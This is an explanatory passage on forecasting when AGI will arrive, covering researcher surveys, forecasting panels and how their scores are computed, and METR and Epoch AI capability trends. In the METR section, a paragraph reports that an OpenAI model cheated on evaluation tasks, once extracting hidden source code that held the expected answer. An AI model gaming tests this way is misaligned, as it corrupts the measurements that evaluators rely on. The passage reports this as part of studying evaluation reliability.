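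The online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. That is a much lower standard than HLMI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives these answers:

| When will AGI exist? | Share |
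|---|---|
| It already does | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% |

About two-thirds of the 103 respondents thought that AGI already existed or would within five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 52.4% of all respondents also thought that reaching AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% thought this of superintelligence. Since 68 people put AGI within five years or in the past and 54 thought it needs a breakthrough, at least 19 must have believed both. Thinking that AGI needs a breakthrough therefore did not always mean thinking it was far away. Some of these people may expect the breakthrough soon, or think that it has already happened.

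The poll is weak evidence about researchers in general. Even if Cybernews had drawn the 103 people at random, the 52.4% could easily be off by ten percentage points. Anyone who had contributed to a preprint qualified, and anyone can post a preprint without review. The timing may also have affected who replied, since the poll took place a month after OpenAI announced the "AGI era" and Jacob Coxon resigned, when people with strong feelings about AI had more reason than usual to respond. More respondents said that recursive self-improvement already exists (26.2%) than said the same of AGI. The question described a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human help. A respondent who noticed only the first half of that description could reasonably say that Claude already qualifies.

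A survey's results can depend more on who takes part than on how many people do. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers at a meeting about existential risk gave a median estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. People who work on the dangers of advanced AI have usually thought about timelines at length, but many of them chose that work because they expected AGI soon.

### Setting 2042 against the claims of 2026

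The fourth round of the AI Impacts survey probably had too few respondents from the companies whose leaders make final-phase claims. AI Impacts invited people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and the leading companies publish there less and less. The median forecast would plausibly have been much earlier if their staff had taken part in proportion to their numbers.

The missing replies from company researchers seem unlikely to have shifted the median forecast by more than a few years. If these researchers should have made up a tenth of the sample, none of them replied, and all of them were certain of HLMI by 2042, adding them would raise the average probability for 2042 from 50% to 55%. The curve was rising by roughly two percentage points a year in the 2023 round, so this would bring the median forward by two or three years. Their absence still matters because they have used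 models that nobody outside their companies has seen, but a survey that weights all answers equally would obscure that knowledge even if they took part.

AI company insiders are difficult to survey separately. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews in autumn 2026 with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety team members were overrepresented, all of which Palisade acknowledges. The interviews show that serious worry exists inside the companies, but not how common it is.

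The answers are also old. The median date became five years earlier in the fourteen months between the last two rounds, and another two years at that pace would put it at about 2033. This is only a guess, because the median had moved by just one year in the six years before that. But AI's results in mathematics and coding in 2026 make it hard to believe that the same people would still say 2042.

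Opinion moved slowly before the recent jump. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which polled respondents in 2012 and 2013, reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Its definition required machines only to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Eleven years later, researchers gave about the same date for machines that outperform everyone at every task.

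The surveys do not show that researchers as a group believed in late 2024 that AI was in its last few years before HLMI. But the final-phase claim was not a fringe view either, because a year earlier the average researcher had given a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every possible task by 2027. Most people would take a 10% chance of that seriously, whatever the median was. Whether AI has in fact come that close is a question about the systems themselves, and surveying people who mostly have not seen the newest ones is a poor way to answer it.

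## Forecasting panels and how their forecasts have scored

Unlike most surveys, forecasting panels ask precise questions with deadlines and score the answers once the outcome is clear. Many panels include superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. In 2026 the median date for AGI was about 2030 on the public platform Metaculus and about 2050 on a panel of experts, though the two used different definitions. Most panels have so far underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests.

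### How to score a forecast

Organisers collect forecasts in several ways. A tournament runs for a fixed period and usually offers prizes. On a standing panel, the same people answer new questions every month or so. On a public platform, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it as news comes in, and the site displays a combined forecast. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

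The usual penalty for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the forecast scored (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. Experts in the same tournament gave a probability nearly four times as high, 8.6%, but their score was only slightly better, at 0.84.

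Under this formula, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect an average penalty of 0.21 if they say 30%, but 0.25 if they say 10% to sound tough-minded or 50% to be safe.

One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in every 43 cases. Calibration is a better test. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions from four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

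The evidence for superforecasters' skill also covers fairly short periods, much shorter than a forecast for 2050 requires. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

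AI forecasters have the same limitation. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026, but the Cup's questions all had answers by then, so the win is weak evidence of anyone's ability to predict when AGI will arrive. An analysis in July suggested that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the analysis compared the newest AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024.

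### The persuasion tournament

The Olympiad forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether accuracy on short-term questions could indicate whose long-term forecasts to trust.

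By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Here are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI benchmarks:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
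| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But both were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, experts expected $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

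Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though there was no sign that even the median did better than extending the trend.

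The tournament also collected much longer-range forecasts. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a 50% chance that what the tournament called advanced AI would exist by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Quoting only one of these figures could make the same forecasters seem fairly open to human-level AI or dismissive of it.

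The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled short-run questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, so accuracy did not help to choose between long-term views. The institute did not test dates for AGI in this way, but the result gives reason to doubt that short-run scores can identify the right timeline.

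### LEAP and its 23%

In June 2025 the institute set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts disagree widely, but not along professional lines, since economists and AI industry staff gave much the same forecasts.

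An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer without human direction. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

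The 23% figure attracted attention because the rapid scenario is close to what company leaders predict. But according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), the institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match. An answer of 23% is therefore a forecast of a vote share, not the chance of rapid progress. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning.

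The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two can be. To adapt his example, suppose someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 90% of panellists to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The vote share they should forecast is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

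Under the same assumptions, someone who expects a vote share of 23% would believe that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. If they instead thought every panellist would judge correctly, they would believe it has a 23% chance. The published figure is therefore compatible with a wide range of opinions about AI.

Few panellists can have done this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The full question ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. titotal thinks many others probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, though nobody can now tell how many did. The original report would be accidentally right about those who did.

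The institute corrected its wording but defended the format. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote of panellists gives a definite number to score against. That aim is reasonable, but the institute could also have asked a plain question, as titotal suggests. The error affects one of the 18 questions and leaves most of the report's findings unchanged.

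Another complaint is that even the slowest scenario is too fast for someone who doubts that robots will be loading dishwashers by 2030, and that a list starting so high may pull answers upwards. The institute ran a related survey with several economists between October 2025 and February 2026, which produced more cautious figures. beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the sample as 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, the superforecasters gave slow progress a 45% chance and the other groups gave it 38–41%. The blog's author took part and was the superforecaster most confident of rapid progress. The two surveys also had different respondents, so the wording of the LEAP question may explain only part of the gap.

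### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked directly about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a stricter definition, which requires AI to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

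These dates again depend on a vote, since AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it has, and they assume that this will happen eventually. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a majority would exist before 2100, and gave 2050 as the middle date if it ever did. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the middle date gives about a 40% chance by 2050. Similar calculations give a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" makes the forecast sound slightly earlier than it is.

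Over the previous nine months, the panel had come to expect a somewhat larger impact from AI. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely match that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% in summer 2025 to 53%.

One of the panel's short-range forecasts was for METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, instead of the usual 50%. The best model stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase that experts had expected by the end of the year.

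How a forecast resolves can depend as much on the resolution rules as on events. In a survey wave that closed on 10 June, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

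In the June and July 2026 wave, panellists forecast what would follow if AI progress up to 2030 were rapid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. That is a large increase, but far short of the tenfold acceleration forecasters often use to define transformative AI. The median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach 10%. Many panellists evidently think AI could match the best humans at most work without transforming the economy, so their forecasts about capability and about economic change should be scored separately.

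### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, each with about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters. Around the summer of 2026, Metaculus gave these dates:

| Question | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

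The weaker standard is roughly that one system can do what a typical college graduate finds easy. Its tests include answering the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from an image and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger standard requires a very hard Turing test, high scores on exam and programming benchmarks, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. AI could automate all office work and still fail to assemble the car, or it might pass every test and still be unable to do many jobs, so neither date is a forecast of AGI in the sense that LEAP used in 2026.

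The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020. It later moved to October 2042, and then to January 2026 within about a year. But January 2026 passed without anyone meeting the conditions, and by the summer the median was twenty months later. The forecasters had been too optimistic about AI, at least under the question's rules. Those rules may explain part of the delay, because no company has much reason to test its best model on an old video game.

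The forecast date for general AI has also moved both ways. It was around the middle of 2030 at some point after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. By 26 February 2026, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was April 2033, and by 15 March it was September 2032. It then moved nearly two years earlier in a few months. A forecast that moves this much in half a year can't be very firm, though a good forecast should also move on important news.

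Some of the site's forecasts do not fit together well. A smaller group of 357 forecasters expected the first superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from different groups can't just be added together, and the robot requirement probably delays the date for general AI, but nobody seems to be making the forecasts consistent. The questions about life after AGI drew even fewer forecasters, with only 35 contributing to the estimate that the world economy would be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI.

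Prediction markets give traders a financial reason to correct mistaken forecasts, but they work best for events in the near future. At 4% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so its price would understate the probability unless the market pays interest on traders' money. Traders also have to guess how the market's operator will interpret "AGI". And someone who expects AGI to upend the economy may not care much about a small payout afterwards.

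### Eighteen months of forecasts

The most detailed recent comparison of AI forecasts with events is by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had joined LEAP in August 2025, so he scored his own forecasts along with other people's. These are the main ones:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
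| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | AI passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
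| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: small | Small so far |

(Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

Todd's forecasts on both benchmarks were higher than most panellists' but still much too low. His worst miss was in mathematics, where he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize standard by December 2027. Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, so Todd's Brier score on that question is 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted anything like this proof.

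Revenue also grew faster than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme. The scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic's actual revenue by then was about $65 billion a year. But Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may turn out too high.

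The panels were about right in forecasting that AI would have little effect on national economic statistics. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed. But the panels underestimated what models could do and what customers would pay.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misjudged the shape of the curve. On the kind of trend he describes, a score that has just risen from 2% to 4% will take about as long to rise from 10% to 20%, but he had expected it to be closer to 12% after that time. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts then improved.

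Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports mixed results for 421 people, most of them junior and half of them expecting high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a set of machine learning research problems. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, where they expected 88% and the best model got 80.9%. They were too low on computer use by about 13 percentage points and on cybersecurity by about 20. Their largest error was on revenue for three leading companies, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion. They also greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

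People who already took rapid AI progress seriously made good benchmark forecasts in 2025. They were self-selected, recruited largely through a newsletter and social media, and may have followed AI news more closely than the average LEAP economist.

Results from an older Metaculus tournament suggest the pattern is longstanding. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. This resembles what Todd found, except that forecasters have since underestimated revenue.

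### From short-range errors to a date for AGI

The scores do not show that forecasts for AGI are decades too late, even though forecasters expected AI's progress in mathematics to come years later than it did.

Todd chose which forecasts to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracked the most publicized predictions instead, and by September it had marked four of the five settled ones as wrong, including Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. Five predictions on an anonymous website are very little evidence, but they show how easily the choice of forecasts can reverse the overall result.

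Todd and the ledger differ partly because they treat lateness differently. Todd thinks that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Either convention is fair, but a final-phase claim is mainly about timing, and an error of a factor of three matters much more for a five-year prediction than for a six-month one.

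The misses also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Epoch AI notes that scores on its survey's benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. On the four AI tests in the 2022 tournament, experts gave the actual outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the tests were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. If all four results reflect one surprise, that language models became good at reasoning, the evidence favours the experts' view by something like 3 or 4 to 1. The right figure is presumably in between, and I would guess nearer the lower one.

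Even a large error in forecasting benchmark scores changes the expected date of AGI only to the extent that the remaining work resembles the benchmarks. Suppose a panellist expects AGI in 24 years, with four years of progress on problems like those in today's tests and then twenty on abilities that nobody yet knows how to test. If AI completes the first part twice as fast as expected, AGI comes two years earlier. It would come twelve years earlier only if all the remaining work consisted of similar problems. The panellist might reasonably move the date by more than two years if better models also speed up research on the missing abilities, but benchmark scores alone can't show that they will.

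People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree about next year's benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher scores than the rest. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Much of the disagreement is about what a high score means for real work, and scoring more benchmark forecasts will not resolve that.

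The misses should still move people towards earlier dates, especially those whose late dates relied on slow progress in mathematics or programming. LEAP's median of 2050 comes from May 2026, six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the panel may well give an earlier year when the institute next surveys it.

A more direct test of the 2022 tournament's forecasts is still to come. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, the superforecasters' penalty will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If he doesn't, both penalties will be below 0.01, and the result will barely distinguish someone who expected AGI in 2035 from someone who expected it in 2100.

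## Trends in measured capability

A single benchmark is a poor measure of the pace of AI progress over several years because it stops being informative once models get nearly every question right. Two measures that cover longer periods are METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Both have risen faster since 2024. But by May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models, and in November the top models on the ECI still fell short of the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own staff.

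### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives some examples. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. The current set has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

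METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

Next, an AI agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is:

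p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses h and β separately for each model, to match its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% time horizon depends on both:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The choice between 50% and 80% makes a big difference. METR's first result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58, which gives these chances of success:

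| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

By this curve, Opus 4.5 would fail nearly three in ten one-hour tasks, though the headline figure alone might suggest it could reliably finish an afternoon's work. Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% figures came from an error by METR, which found in March 2026 that a statistical setting had made all its curves slightly too shallow. This lowered the 80% figures and raised the 50% figures of the strongest models.

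A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore have completed only about two-thirds of these tasks.

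### A doubling every few months

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds. By April 2025 the company's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days over those six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this trend more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are easier for AI than their lengths suggest, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, but the growth rate will be about the same.

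Growth has been faster recently. In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on its present, larger set of tasks:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR had no new results for the oldest models, so the first row of new estimates reuses the old ones.)

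When METR changed its tasks, its estimates of recent doubling times fell by about a fifth, though the models were the same. The newer estimate of 89 days may well be better, since METR also removed or repaired faulty tasks, but it still depends on the choice of tasks.

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That is well above the long-run trend of doubling every seven months, which would have taken the horizon from o3's 121 minutes on the new tasks to about 6 hours by March 2026. Doubling twice as fast, every 105 days, would have given about 18 hours.

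Mythos Preview is the last point on METR's chart, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians. METR added it on 8 May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take 8 hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those.

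The effects were already visible in the result for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Its horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

METR tried several changes to the analysis to see how far that figure would move. In one, it pretended that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. That is a better record than the real one, yet the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The reason is that a few failures on trivial tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve takes longer to come down to 50%. In another test, METR left out the tasks that are publicly available, and the horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

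The task lengths are approximate. METR estimates that 80% of timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed lengths are probably too high on average, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure how large the correction should be.

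OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure. When METR tested it in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these measurements robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the time horizon no longer served its intended purpose.

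### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose that the 50% horizon really was 16 hours in March 2026. A task of 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, is then seven doublings away, because 16 × 2⁷ is 2,048. At 105 days per doubling, AI gets there in about March 2028. At seven months per doubling, it takes until about April 2030. Here are the same calculations for both ends of METR's interval:

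| 50% horizon in March 2026 | 2,000 hours, doubling every 105 days | 2,000 hours, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | June 2028 | October 2030 |
| 16 hours | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| 55 hours | September 2027 | March 2029 |

The projected date depends more on the growth rate than on the starting point. It also changes if 80% success is required. Starting from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, the same growth rates lead to 2,000 hours in about November 2028 or August 2031.

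METR itself advises against extrapolating from measurements in this range, The Decoder reports. Nguyen and Fithian give another reason for caution, that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI, and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

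Beyond 30 hours there could be another flat stretch, which would make the table's dates too late, or a steep one, which would make them too early. METR has no tasks that long, so it cannot check. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth so far. When they estimated the models' abilities without converting them into hours, the results matched METR's chart almost exactly after rescaling.

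### How long a horizon would be enough

Even a correct extrapolation would not show when transformative AI will arrive, because nobody has established what time horizon it requires. The 2,000 hours used above is a convenient round number. Kwa and colleagues used one working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees often become useful after about a month. An AI that could handle a month-long task might be able to learn the background to a job as they do. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, AI would reach this level in about March 2027 at the faster rate and March 2028 at the slower one. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029.

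METR measures task length by timing people who are new to each task, like a contractor in the first week, rather than experienced employees. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of some of its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. By that ratio, a 16-hour task might take someone who knows the project between one and three hours. The comparison used only a handful of tasks, but it suggests that a model with a 16-hour horizon is much less useful to an established team than it sounds.

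People also disagree about whether very long tasks need different skills. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) that many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point. They reason that an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also manage several months. A reader objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily guide a million-line software project for several years. The objection seems right about people, but they also have to learn to stay organised for that long, and an AI might get better at that without gaining a senior engineer's judgement.

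The parts of a METR task must depend on each other, as when each fix to a complicated program reveals a new fault. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people or copies of an AI could do them at once. The time horizon an AI needs to do AI research depends partly on how much of that research is connected in this way and how much a company can split into short pieces.

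How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on how easily its failures can be spotted. If a good result is obvious at a glance, a 50% success rate may be enough. But if a project has ten consecutive steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, and nobody checks them, the whole project will be right only about 11% of the time. Forecasts based on time horizons must assume a task length and a level of reliability, and different assumptions can move the predicted date by years.

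### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's method needs tasks with known human times, which are slow and expensive to collect. The ECI avoids this by using existing benchmark results, from 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The model's expected score is then:

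score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the scores at once, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose the oldest of three models scores 50% on an easy benchmark, the middle one scores 90% on that benchmark and 50% on a harder one, and the newest scores 90% on the harder one. If scores rise equally fast with capability on both benchmarks, the newest model is as far above the middle one as the middle one is above the oldest.

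ECI scores have no natural unit. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 154 in November 2025, but readers can't tell what either model can do without converting its score back into expected benchmark scores. A time horizon is easier to understand, but the ECI draws on a much wider range of tests.

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. These dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are trained largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). Reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI found, compared with 6 for other models.

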